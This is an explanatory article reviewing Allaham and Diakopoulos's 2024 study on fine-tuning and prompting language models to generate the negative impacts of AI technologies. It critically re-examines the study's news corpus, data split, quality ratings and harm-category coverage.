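# Allaham and Diakopoulos on using language models to anticipate the negative impacts of AI

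## Anticipatory governance and the design of the study

Anticipatory governance is the practice of identifying the possible consequences of a technology early enough for those responsible to act on them. Practitioners list the harms a technology could plausibly cause, without forecasting which will occur, and then press developers, regulators or funders to prevent them. For AI, the list often takes the form of an impact assessment, a structured account of how a proposed system may affect people and their surroundings. Researchers have recently asked whether language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can help write these assessments. Mowafak Allaham and Nicholas Diakopoulos (2024) tested this at Northwestern University in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Supporting Anticipatory Impact Assessment*. They gave four models short descriptions of AI technologies, had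 each model write one harm per description, and compared the results with the harms that news outlets had reported.

### Why foresight is hard, and who has tried it

AI's harms rarely come from the software alone. When a facial recognition system matches a photograph to the wrong person, the error leads to a wrongful conviction only if police and courts act on it. Allaham and Diakopoulos attribute the difficulty of anticipating AI's harms to the way AI becomes entangled with human behaviour and policy. Anyone trying to anticipate them has to know how developers designed, trained and deployed a system, and imagine what people and institutions will do with it.

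Attempts to anticipate harms often lack imagination. *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment*, which takes its title from a phrase Arthur C. Clarke used in 1962, criticizes research on computational harms for relying on a small set of examples, mostly cases where a system distributes opportunities unfairly or misrepresents a group. There is also no neutral inventory of harms to check a list against. In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability*, Metcalf, Moss, Watkins and colleagues (2021) studied the history of impact assessment in other fields and concluded that an "impact" is an evaluative construct, with each field having its own norms for what counts as one. Scoring a list of impacts therefore requires choosing whose norms to use, and Allaham and Diakopoulos chose those of news editors.

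Most organised attempts at foresight have relied on experts. Some researchers have drawn up checklists with practitioners, but critics say these are too broad and ignore the differences between technologies, uses and the people affected. Grant-makers and conferences have tried expert review. NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, asked researchers to write about the possible consequences of their own work. Allaham and Diakopoulos object that experts with similar backgrounds and experience tend to worry about similar things, and that their blind spots carry over into the assessment.

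In 2022, Julia Barnett and Diakopoulos recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to anticipate the social effects of automated decision-making. A crowd offers more varied perspectives than a panel, but perceptions of AI differ markedly between countries, and a crowd will mostly name the harms that its own culture considers important. Allaham and Diakopoulos add that these methods don't give developers an easy way to brainstorm early in a project.

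There is less evidence against the older methods than this list of complaints suggests. Impact assessment forms range from open-ended questionnaires to graded score-cards, and *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023) notes that hardly anyone had tested them. In its classroom study, teams completed one of three prominent forms for an imaginary video chatbot, and the researchers concluded that the forms can prompt people to imagine harms. Allaham and Diakopoulos compare models with one another and with the news, but not with a panel, a crowd, or the people whose brainstorming the models are supposed to help.

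Others had already used language models to brainstorm the harms of AI. Buçinca, Pham and colleagues (2023) built *AHA!* (Anticipating Harms of AI) around OpenAI's GPT-3. A user describes a planned deployment and ways the system might misbehave. GPT-3 then writes short sketches of the system in use, which serve to draw out examples of harm to the different people involved. *Farsight* (2024), published within weeks of the first version of Allaham and Diakopoulos's paper, arranges the work as a tree. The model proposes uses for an application, then the people each use affects, then harms to those people, and the developer edits the branches or adds new ones. A third tool, BLIP, has the source material most like Allaham and Diakopoulos's. According to *RiskLens* (2026), it extracts the undesirable consequences of digital technologies from online articles and sorts them.

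Allaham and Diakopoulos saw a lack of evaluation in this line of work. If people are going to rely on such tools, somebody has to check whether the harms make sense and whether a model keeps producing the same few kinds.

### Models, prompts and fine-tuning

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue the text a user gives it, called the prompt. A completion model only continues the prompt, so it may follow a question with more questions instead of an answer. Developers make an instruction-based model by training a completion model further on requests and suitable responses. Allaham and Diakopoulos used two instruction-based models, GPT-4 from OpenAI and Mistral-7B-Instruct from the French company Mistral. Anyone can download the Mistral model, which has about seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), few enough to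 run on one rented processor.

Zero-shot prompting means asking a model to do a task without showing it any examples. The prompt for GPT-4 described a technology and told the model to write one negative impact of it in a single sentence. Designers of later tools still ask for one harm at a time, but they give the model more guidance. For example, the prompt in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (2026) asks GPT-4.1 for one specific risk of a given use of AI, and includes six risk categories and examples of a vague answer and a specific one.

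Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on many examples of one task. Allaham and Diakopoulos fine-tuned GPT-3 and the completion version of Mistral-7B on thousands of descriptions, each followed by a harm taken from the news, so that the models could then describe a harm when given only a description. They chose completion models partly because no collection of instructions and answers about AI's harms existed, and building one would have required experts and practitioners to supply and validate the questions. As a result, the fine-tuned models differ from the instruction-based ones in two ways. They were trained on the news examples, and they lack general training in following requests. Either difference could explain a gap between the two groups.

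### A preprint in two versions

On 31 January 2024, Allaham and Diakopoulos posted their paper on arXiv, a server that does not require peer review, under the title *Supporting Anticipatory Governance using LLMs*. They revised and retitled it on 20 May 2024. A short version with Kimon Kieslich, *Towards Leveraging News Media to Support Impact Assessment of AI Technologies*, appeared as a poster at Evaluating Evaluations, a NeurIPS 2024 workshop.

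The full-length study is a preprint. Its May version bears a 2024 copyright notice from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), but the study did not appear that year at AIES, the conference on AI, ethics and society that carries AAAI's name. The only paper by Diakopoulos that dblp lists in the AIES 2024 proceedings is a different one, written with Barnett and Kieslich, and the conference's programmes of oral and poster sessions do not include the study. The copyright notice is weak evidence of publication, since the January version has one in another publisher's style, with a row of Xs where the identifier should be.

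Both versions contain the same ratings and the same shares for each category of harm. In January, Allaham and Diakopoulos presented their ten categories of harm as the paper's first contribution and called them a taxonomy. In May, they led with the quality of the models' output and called the categories a typology. The differences in method matter more for checking the work, because each version omits steps described in the other. The researchers explained in January how they discarded 8,260 of the impacts they had extracted, but left this out in May, when they first reported a check on 20 articles and specified that they had divided the data at random.

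### The news corpus

The January version also contains the fuller argument for using news. Editors decide which outcomes of AI deserve public scrutiny, so coverage reflects a professional judgement of what counts as harm. It is also constantly updated, unlike a list drawn up by experts, which goes out of date. Allaham and Diakopoulos did not claim that news was the only or the best basis, and they acknowledged that it has biases.

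Allaham and Diakopoulos began by collecting keywords that journalists use. They retrieved 612 New York Times articles on AI, published between January 2017 and May 2023, extracted the common phrases of one to three words, and picked out 31 by hand. They took nine more phrases from 2,724 articles about 529 incidents in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures. The forty keywords include "machine learning", "ChatGPT" and "predictive policing". A few, such as "virtual reality" and "weapons system", apply well beyond AI.

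The researchers then searched Google News for each keyword, limiting the search to English-language articles from 1 January 2020 to 1 June 2023, and filtered the results.

| Stage | Articles left |
|---|---|
| Google News results for the forty keywords | 665,965 |
| Full text retrieved | 595,371 |
| At least one exact keyword match | 240,850 |
| From news outlets with 100 or more such articles | 91,930 |
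| Negative impacts found by GPT-3.5 | 17,590 |

The 240,850 matching articles came from 11,980 websites. The researchers kept the 402 websites with at least 100 articles each (they call this the top 5%, although it is closer to 3%), then removed government agencies, universities and company blogs, leaving 266 outlets. The 100-article minimum favours prolific publishers and would exclude a local paper that covered AI a few dozen times in three and a half years.

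The researchers located each outlet using the address on its website and found outlets in 30 countries, but nearly two thirds of the 91,930 articles came from American outlets (37,056) and Indian ones (22,104). Britain followed with 8,543, then Canada with 2,480 and China with 1,815. The search covered only English, so the articles from countries such as China, Israel and Germany are those that outlets there publish for English readers.

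### From articles to pairs

There were too many articles to read (91,930), and no existing classifier could pick out descriptions of AI's impacts. Allaham and Diakopoulos therefore used a version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 that could process a full article at once. They prompted it to summarize the negative impacts "explicitly mentioned" in each article, or to return a fixed phrase if there were none. It returned impacts for 17,590 articles, or 19.1%. They note that this agrees with earlier work, which found that American newspapers discussed AI's benefits more than its risks.

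It is hard to judge how far to trust the 19.1% figure. The researchers tried the prompt on 20 articles, which they describe as a random set from their sample, and every output contained at least one negative impact related to the technology in the article. But if about one article in five mentions harm, a random draw of 20 should contain about four that do, and the odds that all 20 would are less than one in a hundred trillion. Perhaps the 20 came from articles already known to discuss harm. In that case the check shows that the prompt works on such articles, but not how often GPT-3.5 invented a harm or overlooked one. The other, worse possibility is that GPT-3.5 may have been reporting harms that the journalists had not written about. The researchers later tightened the prompt. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), a follow-up to the study, they defined a negative impact,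 asked for one sentence on each and forbade made-up details.

The researchers used a separate prompt to have GPT-3.5 write a functional description for each article. Each description was one paragraph on what the technology does, where people use it and whom it concerns, "without mentioning any negative aspects or concerns", because naming the harm would have revealed the answer. They set the model to vary its output very little, told it to work step by step and not to make anything up, and judged the descriptions of the same 20 articles to be accurate. They also wanted the format to work for other documents, so they tried it on their own paper by turning its abstract into a functional description and generating harms from that.

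The appendix has several of these descriptions, and a few are flawed. One, about cloned voices, mentions that research labs use watermarks to detect them and that certain programs are "helping to provide protection", which strongly hints that people need protecting. Another describes AI as "a mechanism that abstracts and reacts to content like humans" and mentions both risk assessment in the courts and chatbots on social media, so it would be difficult to write a specific harm for it.

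GPT-3.5 had extracted 45,949 impacts in all, and some of them leaned positive. The January version contains the procedure for removing these:

1. Software grouped sentences of similar meaning into 3,782 clusters. The researchers set the minimum size at five sentences, so that less prominent harms would survive.
2. A sentiment classifier, a program that scores the tone of a text, rated the sentence at the centre of each cluster.
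3. Clusters whose central sentence scored below 0.9 for negative tone went out whole. That removed 774 clusters with 8,260 impacts and left 37,689.

Tone is a rough proxy for harm. If the impact at the centre of a cluster described a harm in sober language, the whole cluster could be discarded, and Allaham and Diakopoulos give no sample of what they removed. They also report 17,590 articles both before and after this step, but it would be surprising if every article still had at least one impact after 18% of the impacts were removed.

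The researchers then paired each remaining impact with the functional description from the same article, so an article with three harms produced three pairs with the same description. They put only one impact in each pair because they wanted a model that users could run repeatedly to generate as many harms as they liked. An example in the appendix has the same form as the training pairs, but its impact was written by the fine-tuned Mistral-7B. The description describes driverless cars as vehicles that operate without a human driver, obey traffic rules and are being tested in San Francisco, Phoenix, Austin and Los Angeles. It lists General Motors' Cruise and Google's sibling Waymo as stakeholders, and members of the public who share the roads with the cars as users. The impact is that driverless cars "may not be as cautious as human drivers, leading to more accidents".

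### The split

Allaham and Diakopoulos randomly split the 37,689 pairs into 32,035 for training, 5,140 for validation (checking a model's progress during fine-tuning) and 514 for testing. They kept the training set large to preserve the variety of harms in the news, and the test set small so that every generated sentence could be rated by hand. Each of the four models wrote one impact for every test description.

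Splitting the pairs at random is risky when several share a description, and the researchers do not say whether they kept all the pairs from one article on the same side of the split. Each article produced a little over two pairs on average, and training and validation together took nearly 99% of the pairs. Unless the researchers kept articles whole, almost every test description from an article with several harms had already appeared in fine-tuning, paired with a different harm from the same article. In January they wrote of splitting "the news article dataset", which might mean that they kept articles whole, but the sizes they give are counts of pairs.

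GPT-4 and Mistral-7B-Instruct were not fine-tuned on these pairs. Any overlap would have made it easier for the fine-tuned models to generate harms that fit the description and resemble those in the news, and the study compares the four models on both qualities.

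## How good the generated impacts were

### Prompts and training

Allaham and Diakopoulos gave GPT-4 and Mistral-7B-Instruct nearly identical one-sentence prompts. They cut off both models' output at 25 tokens, or about 19 English words, to make it resemble the impacts in the news data.

The fine-tuned models needed no instructions. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 through OpenAI's service, using its automatic settings of two epochs (complete passes through the training pairs) and 38 pairs per update. They trained Mistral-7B themselves and tried to match those settings, using two epochs and 32 pairs per update, for about 2,000 updates.

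Allaham and Diakopoulos used QLoRA (quantized low-rank adaptation) to reduce the memory needed for fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts every parameter, which takes a lot of memory for a model with seven billion. QLoRA stores the original parameters at reduced precision, typically four bits each, and leaves them unchanged while it trains a small set of additional ones. It adds the product of two thin grids of numbers, B and A, to an existing grid W, so that the model computes with W + BA. For example, if W has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B is 16 columns wide and A is 16 rows deep, the two together hold about 131,000, and only those change. Fine-tuning Mistral-7B this way took about four hours on one A100, an Nvidia data-centre processor, through Google's Colab service.

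### The ratings

The researchers first checked validity, meaning whether a text described a negative impact at all, and not a benefit or a general remark. Texts that failed received no further ratings. For the rest, the researchers chose criteria by imagining what a user of such a tool would care about:

- Coherence consisted of two yes-or-no questions: whether the text was a complete sentence, and whether it mentioned more than one impact.
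- Granularity was the level of detail, rated "too concise", "could explain more" or "sufficient".
- Relevance to stakeholders was how well the impact fitted the people and organisations in the description, on a three-point scale from irrelevant to very relevant.
- Relevance to function used the same scale for how well the impact fitted what the technology does.
- Plausibility was how reasonable it is to conclude that the impact could happen, given what people know about technology and society. The options were "not", "somewhat" and "very" plausible.

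All four models did well on most of these. In the table below, the first row covers all 514 outputs of each model, and the other rows cover only the valid ones.

| Rating | GPT-4 | Mistral-7B-Instruct | GPT-3, fine-tuned | Mistral-7B, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid negative impact | 514 (100%) | 514 (100%) | 439 (85.4%) | 467 (90.9%) |
| Complete sentence | 100% | 93.0% | 93.8% | 95.5% |
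| Only one impact | 96.7% | 89.9% | 90.0% | 93.4% |
| Sufficient detail | 20.8% | 37.5% | 13.0% | 16.9% |
| Very relevant to stakeholders | 94.0% | 80.9% | 85.6% | 93.4% |
| Very relevant to function | 75.3% | 79.6% | 85.2% | 88.0% |
| Very plausible | 99.4% | 98.1% | 91.3% | 95.7% |

One test description was about Neuralink's plan to implant a chip in the skull so that people with disabilities could walk, see or communicate again. The fine-tuned Mistral-7B generated "the potential for misuse of Neuralink technology for mind control", which the researchers rated somewhat plausible. They gave the top rating to a privacy risk generated by GPT-4, that hackers might gain access to a person's thoughts and experiences.

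Every model was weakest on detail. For example, GPT-3 wrote that using AI to manipulate voters could reduce trust in politics. The researchers wanted to know how the manipulation would work, and preferred a GPT-4 sentence that mentioned targeted and misleading information.

The relevance of a generated impact depends partly on the description the model receives. One description that led to an irrelevant impact says that AI can detect forced labour in supply chains, improve crop yields, help catch poachers and protect endangered species, without focusing on one technology whose harms the model could describe.

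### Whether the small model matched GPT-4

Allaham and Diakopoulos conclude that the impacts from the fine-tuned Mistral-7B tend to be "qualitatively on par" with GPT-4's. But their percentages for GPT-4 are out of all 514 outputs, while those for Mistral-7B leave out the 47 that failed the validity check. The table below recalculates the percentages from the paper's counts, out of 514 for every model.

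| Share of all 514 outputs (recalculated) | GPT-4 | Mistral-7B-Instruct | GPT-3, fine-tuned | Mistral-7B, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very relevant to stakeholders | 94.0% | 80.9% | 73.2% | 84.8% |
| Very relevant to function | 75.3% | 79.6% | 72.8% | 80.0% |
| Very plausible | 99.4% | 98.1% | 78.0% | 87.0% |

Mistral-7B's lead over GPT-4 in relevance to function shrinks from almost 13 percentage points to less than five, or 24 outputs. A gap at least that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time, according to a rough significance test that treats the two sets of outputs as independent samples. On plausibility, Mistral-7B is now 12 points behind GPT-4. GPT-3 drops from second place to last on relevance to function.

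Whether the denominator should include useless sentences depends on how the output is used. About one in eleven of Mistral-7B's sentences were useless. Someone brainstorming can skip them, but they should be counted if software copies the output straight into an impact assessment.

The claim holds up better for outputs that were both very plausible and very relevant to function. The paper gives only a separate total for each rating, but these totals give a range for the overlap. Of GPT-4's 514 outputs, 511 were very plausible and 387 were very relevant, so between 384 and 387 were both. The same arithmetic gives between 391 and 411 for the fine-tuned Mistral-7B, so the smaller model produced at least as many impacts that met both standards in the same number of attempts.

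But Mistral-7B-Instruct produced between 399 and 409 without any training on news, and all of its outputs were valid. It also produced more than twice as many sufficiently detailed impacts as the fine-tuned version. Quality alone gives little reason to fine-tune a model on news, so the case for doing so has to rest on the range of harms.

### How far to trust the ratings

The plausibility ratings barely separate the models. Of the 1,934 valid impacts, the researchers rated 1,863 (96%) very plausible, 71 somewhat plausible and none implausible. A scale with ratings this uniform can detect a model that writes nonsense, but it can't rank good ones. "Plausible" is an easy standard to meet, since almost any harm that a fluent model writes about facial recognition or chatbots could happen. Low ratings were also rare for longer texts. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation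 of Interventions* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2026) used a model aligned with lay people's ratings to score short stories about AI harms, and plausibility fell below 3 out of 5 in fewer than 0.1% of cases.

The validity check may also have been lenient. The accepted impacts from the fine-tuned Mistral-7B include a "need for a global regulatory framework for AI" and a need for international agreements on autonomous weapons. These are remedies, and the reader has to infer the harm.

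The ratings for detail are harder to interpret because of the 25-token limit, which leaves room for about 19 words. GPT-4 "could explain more" in 79% of its outputs. The limit may well have made its outputs less detailed, since one of its sentences was 41 words long when the researchers ran the same prompt on a description of their own paper. But the limit can't be the whole explanation, because Mistral-7B-Instruct had the same limit and did better, while the two fine-tuned models, for which the researchers mention no limit, did worse. The fine-tuned models probably learned brevity from the one-sentence summaries in their training pairs.

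A token limit isn't visible to the model and can cut off its text mid-sentence, yet the researchers rated all 514 of GPT-4's outputs as complete sentences. The outputs may have been unusually short for the test descriptions. If not, either the limit didn't work as described or the completeness ratings were generous.

A more serious problem is that Allaham and Diakopoulos don't report how many people rated the impacts, how often they agreed, or whether they knew which model had written each text. Knowing the model could have influenced the ratings, because the difference between "somewhat" and "very" relevant is a matter of judgement and the researchers had a hypothesis about fine-tuning. In the follow-up study, *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, two of the researchers independently sorted 1,060 impacts into categories and reported a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.97, where 1 is perfect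 agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

Raters probably agree more easily on what type of harm an output describes than on how good the output is. *LITMUS* (2026) describes a system that checks the risks of a planned use of AI against the scientific literature. In a test of that system, human experts judged relevance in 50 cases and were unanimous in only 27. If the raters in the 2024 study disagreed as often, a gap of 24 outputs between two models would mean very little.

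### Plausibility and accuracy

Plausibility can't be checked by waiting to see what happens, as a forecast can, because a harm that never occurs may still have been plausible, especially if the warning led someone to prevent it. Plausibility also isn't the same as probability, since someone could reasonably call both a data leak and a fatal software error in a hospital "very plausible" while expecting one to be a thousand times more common than the other.

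Foresight researchers treat plausibility as necessary but not sufficient for a good scenario, and they have not agreed on what it is or how to measure it, according to *Understanding "plausibility"* (Urueña López, 2019), which Allaham and Diakopoulos cite for their definition. *Plausibility indications in future scenarios* (2013) proposes a stricter standard than the 2024 rubric. It considers a scenario sufficiently plausible if there is enough evidence to consider it "occurrable". Under that standard, a rater would need to point to evidence, such as a similar incident or a known weakness in the technology.

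Urueña López also distinguishes between using plausibility to screen out futures that don't deserve attention and using it to help people anticipate. The 2024 ratings use it mainly for screening. That can work against a brainstorming tool, because it favors familiar harms over strange ones. A developer who had already thought about hackers might get more from discussing whether a brain implant could influence its user than from another reminder about privacy, even if mind control through an implant sounds like science fiction and perhaps deserved its low rating.

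The wording of an impact can also affect its rating. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) collected 3,000 human ratings of how plausible answers to commonsense questions were. The ratings shifted when people also saw a language model's arguments for or against the answer. The study covered commonsense questions rather than AI harms, but the Neuralink outputs differ in a similar way, since GPT-4's sentence explains how the harm would come about and Mistral-7B's only names it. Some of GPT-4's advantage in plausibility may therefore come from better explanations.

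Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia (2026) later separated the concepts more carefully in *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks*, using different scales for whether a risk could realistically arise, how likely it is, how specific it is to the use, and how novel it is. Their scores are less useful as evidence about models. Five experts rated 244 risks that people had proposed in workshops, and the models' outputs appear to have received the scores of whichever human risks they matched. This method could not score a model's risk if nobody in the workshops had mentioned it.

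### Ratings of later models' output

The best direct evidence since 2024 comes from people judging risks in their own jobs. In *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills*, La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, to describe 8,356 risks of using AI agents (AI systems that pursue goals with some independence) for particular work tasks. Forty-five workers from ten occupations each rated ten risks from their own occupation. Their 450 ratings covered only about 100 different risks, with four or five people rating each one.

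On five-point scales, the workers gave averages of 4.03 for plausibility, 3.94 for connection to the task and 3.70 for usefulness. Originality, which Allaham and Diakopoulos did not rate, averaged a middling 2.96. These ratings can't be used to judge whether GPT-4o mini is better than the models of 2023, because the scales and tasks are different and the workers rated no human-written risks for comparison.

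La Malfa and colleagues also had another model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, rate all 8,356 risks. Its ratings averaged 4.81 for plausibility and 1.80 for originality. The workers saw only a sample, so the comparison is not exact, but the gap in originality is large. The researchers suggest that the model had already encountered similar risks in its training data. A developer who replaced the workers with this model would have got plausibility scores even closer to the top of the scale.

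High ratings for single impacts don't guarantee that a team will write a better assessment. *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* reports ten workshops with 54 participants, some with AI assistance and some without. The assistance improved the teams' assessments of a companion chatbot, but brought only limited improvement for a system that allocates donated kidneys. The researchers suggest that current AI may help less with tasks that require deep expertise. The sample descriptions in Allaham and Diakopoulos's appendix are mostly of familiar technologies such as ChatGPT, cloned voices and driverless cars, so the high scores in their study may not carry over to specialised systems.

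## How wide a range of harms the models covered

Fine-tuning a model on news would be worthwhile if it led the model to name kinds of harm that other models leave out. To check this, Allaham and Diakopoulos derived a list of kinds of harm from the impacts described in the news.

### Ten categories from the news

Allaham and Diakopoulos used BERTopic, a topic-modelling program that finds recurring themes in a large collection of texts without a preset list. BERTopic turns each sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, groups sentences with similar numbers, and picks out the words that are common in one group and rare in the others. In the January version, they ran it on 3,008 sentences, one from the centre of each cluster that had passed the filter for tone, and got ten topics. They named each topic after reading its keywords and three typical sentences, then gave that name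 to every impact in the clusters whose central sentences belonged to the topic.

- Societal impacts: disinformation, deepfakes used for blackmail or fraud, and systems that misidentify people of colour or transgender people.
- Economic impacts: mostly lost jobs.
- Privacy: mostly surveillance through facial recognition.
- Accuracy and reliability: chatbots that make things up, and people who trust machines too much.
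- AI governance: missing regulation, and systems whose decisions nobody can explain.
- Physical and digital harms: wrongful convictions, sexually explicit chatbots, warfare and threats to humanity's survival.
- Security: cyberattacks, malware and phishing.
- AI-generated content: the difficulty of telling fake images, voices and essays from real ones.
- Autonomous system safety: crashes of driverless cars, and civilians killed by drones.
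- Miscellaneous impacts: everything else, from the carbon emissions of data centres to chatbots that make vulnerable people feel loved.

These categories overlap. A false facial recognition match could count as a societal impact or a digital harm, and a scam with a cloned voice could count as a societal impact or a problem of AI-generated content. The categories also differ greatly in size. Societal impacts make up nearly 45% of the corpus, so a model whose output mentioned disinformation but never discrimination would still count as covering the largest category.

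### What each model covered

The researchers manually sorted the models' output into the same ten categories. The table shows the percentage of impacts in each category for the whole news corpus, the 514 test items and the four models. The figures for the fine-tuned models cover only their valid impacts.

| Category | Whole corpus | Test set | GPT-4 | Mistral-7B-Instruct | GPT-3, fine-tuned | Mistral-7B, fine-tuned |
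|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Societal impacts | 44.7 | 42.0 | 26.7 | 25.3 | 36.0 | 41.8 |
| Privacy | 9.8 | 16.5 | 23.7 | 16.9 | 13.0 | 9.9 |
| Economic impacts | 10.8 | 9.9 | 24.5 | 33.5 | 8.9 | 13.9 |
| Accuracy and reliability | 3.2 | 7.2 | 9.3 | 7.0 | 11.2 | 8.8 |
| AI governance | 4.6 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 9.1 | 6.4 |
| Miscellaneous impacts | 8.5 | 6.4 | 3.7 | 8.4 | 9.6 | 7.7 |
| Physical and digital harms | 6.2 | 5.3 | 7.8 | 4.7 | 4.1 | 7.1 |
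| Security | 2.8 | 2.3 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 4.8 | 0.6 |
| AI-generated content | 3.1 | 1.9 | 0 | 0 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Autonomous system safety | 6.3 | 1.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 2.3 | 3.0 |

Both fine-tuned models covered all ten categories. GPT-4 produced nothing on AI-generated content or autonomous system safety, and Mistral-7B-Instruct produced nothing on AI governance or AI-generated content. The differences in the large categories involve far more impacts than these gaps, which Allaham and Diakopoulos emphasise. For example, GPT-4 named an economic harm for 126 of the 514 descriptions and Mistral-7B-Instruct for 172, while the test set contains 51 economic harms.

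For the description of driverless cars, for example, both instruction-based models named job losses among taxi or truck drivers, while the fine-tuned Mistral-7B named accidents. Either could happen, but accidents are arguably the closer fit because the description mentions other road users and not professional drivers. Job loss is a plausible harm of almost any AI system, which may be why models name it so often when limited to one sentence.

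### Concentration and match

To summarise the table, the researchers calculated a Gini coefficient for each column. Economists use this number to measure inequality of income. Here it measures how unevenly the impacts are spread over the categories:

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄)

In this formula, xᵢ is the number of impacts in category i, n is the number of categories and x̄ is the average number of impacts per category. G is 0 if every category has the same number of impacts. With ten categories, its maximum is 0.9, which it reaches if all the impacts fall into one category.

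The test set scored 0.51, and the fine-tuned Mistral-7B and GPT-3 models scored 0.50 and 0.44. GPT-4 scored 0.55 and Mistral-7B-Instruct 0.58. The researchers call the differences minor but also take them as evidence that the fine-tuned models are "closely aligned" with the test set.

The Gini coefficient doesn't show which categories are large. If a model had the test set's shares but with two swapped, so that 42% of its impacts were about security and 2.3% were societal, its coefficient would still be 0.51, the same as the test set's. GPT-3's reported coefficient differs from the test set's by 0.07 and GPT-4's by 0.04, although GPT-3's shares are much closer to the test set's in most categories.

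A more direct measure is half the sum of the absolute differences between two columns. It gives the percentage of impacts in one column that would have to change category for the two columns to match. The distances below are calculated from the published shares and do not appear in the paper.

| | Test set | GPT-4 | Mistral-7B-Instruct | GPT-3, fine-tuned | Mistral-7B, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
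| Gini coefficient (reported) | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| Distance from test set, in points (calculated) | – | 27.6 | 27.0 | 12.6 | 10.5 |
| Distance from whole corpus, in points (calculated) | 13.3 | 36.0 | 34.2 | 18.7 | 11.4 |

This measure supports the researchers' conclusion better than their own measure does. Two random samples of about 500 impacts from the same pool would typically differ by six or seven points, so the fine-tuned Mistral-7B comes fairly close to the test set, but GPT-4 does not.

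The last row of the table shows that the test set is 13 points from the corpus it came from, though a random draw of 514 impacts should be only about five points away. The test set has 85 privacy impacts where about 50 would be expected, and six on autonomous system safety where about 32 would be expected. Either the split wasn't random, or the researchers labelled the test items differently from the rest of the corpus. This doesn't overturn the result, because the models keep almost the same order whichever column serves as the standard, but a few points' difference in any one category isn't very meaningful.

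### Whether GPT-4 is biased

Allaham and Diakopoulos infer from the missing categories that state-of-the-art models have a "potential bias". There are several reasons to be careful with that inference, some stronger than others.

The fine-tuned models had learned from the same corpus that supplied the test set, so their output should resemble the test set if the fine-tuning worked. The result is still useful because it shows that two passes through the data were enough to move a small model's output towards the proportions in the news. But it can't show that those proportions are correct. A model that names an economic harm for a quarter of AI technologies is biased only if there is some reason to think that a tenth is the right share.

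Each model also named only one harm per description, which would naturally be the most prominent one. GPT-4 could have ranked accidents second for every vehicle in the test set, and autonomous system safety would still have scored zero. When the researchers asked GPT-4 for five impacts of their own method, it gave several kinds, including biased training data, less involvement of human experts, and a loss of public trust in governance. Asking each of the four models for ten harms per description and counting the categories would have been a fairer test of range.

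GPT-4 produced no impacts in two categories, AI-generated content and autonomous system safety. Chance does not explain this, even though the categories account for only 16 of the 514 test items (ten and six, respectively). A model that named such harms as often as the news does would almost never produce none in 514 attempts. The fine-tuned Mistral-7B produced 18 impacts in these categories and GPT-3 produced 15. The two categories are also more common in the whole corpus, where they make up 9.3% of impacts. A test set with the same proportions would have had about 48 of them.

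GPT-4 produced four impacts in the AI governance category, and Mistral-7B-Instruct produced none. Many entries in this category are calls for regulation, which are arguably not impacts. For the same technology, the fine-tuned Mistral-7B called for a global regulatory framework, while GPT-4 wrote that people could use the technology to spread fake news. It seems odd to count the call for regulation as wider coverage. But the overall mismatch doesn't depend on this category. Removing it and recalculating the shares still leaves GPT-4 about 25 points from the test set and the fine-tuned Mistral-7B about 11.

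The evidence therefore better supports the claim that the models favored some kinds of harm than the claim that they missed others. When asked for a single harm, one of these instruction-based models had a one in four or one in three chance of giving an economic one. It is unknown whether this is still true of current models, since no study appears to have repeated the comparison with models from 2025 or 2026. The workshop paper by Allaham and colleagues reuses the same data and four models.

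### What the news leaves out

All of this uses news coverage as the standard. In the workshop paper, Allaham and colleagues argue that this is reasonable partly because news coverage affects which impacts the public considers important, and public opinion in turn affects regulation. They add that good journalism presents the views of several parties, so it may include the concerns of groups that expert assessments usually overlook. The researchers also hoped that drawing on many outlets and countries would "at least somewhat mitigate" the biases of the news.

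Drawing on many news outlets doesn't help with a harm that most of them neglect. Allaham and Diakopoulos noticed very few impacts about existential threats in the news coverage, and none about alienation or loss of agency, both of which appear in scholarly lists of AI's harms. Loss of agency means that people hand important decisions to AI systems, or lose control over them, and end up feeling powerless or less able to think for themselves. The workshop paper reports that the fine-tuned models' output lacked these harms as well. A developer who fine-tunes a model on news to fill the gaps in GPT-4's output may therefore introduce different gaps.

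The coverage scores don't account for harms missing from the news, because Allaham and Diakopoulos took their categories from the news. One test description was about researchers who use ChatGPT to help write papers. The fine-tuned Mistral-7B raised concerns about the text's authenticity, which fall under the category of AI-generated content. GPT-4 wrote that relying on ChatGPT could reduce critical thinking, and Allaham and Diakopoulos present this as an example of GPT-4 missing that category. But a decline in critical thinking is close to loss of agency, a harm they couldn't find in the news. If they had taken their categories from the scholarly literature, they might have counted the same answers in GPT-4's favour.

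### Differences between countries and outlets

In 2024 the researchers left the effects of political leaning, geography and the credibility of outlets to later work. They then examined political leaning and geography in two studies with Kieslich, both based on articles from January 2022 to October 2024 found through GDELT, a database of worldwide news coverage. They did not fine-tune any models in either study.

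The larger one, *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, covers 47,731 impacts from 16,312 articles in 27 countries. OpenAI's GPT-4o summarised and sorted them. It was not very good at the sorting: on a scale where 1 is perfect, its average F1 score, which penalises both wrong labels and missed cases, was 0.60. The researchers therefore reported only the six categories in which it found at least 70% of the cases that human coders had identified. An article could count towards more than one of them:

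- Societal risks, which here include lost jobs and political manipulation, appeared in 50.6% of articles.
- Legal and rights-related risks appeared in 32.9%.
- Cognitive risks, such as relying too much on AI or losing human contact, appeared in 14.2%.
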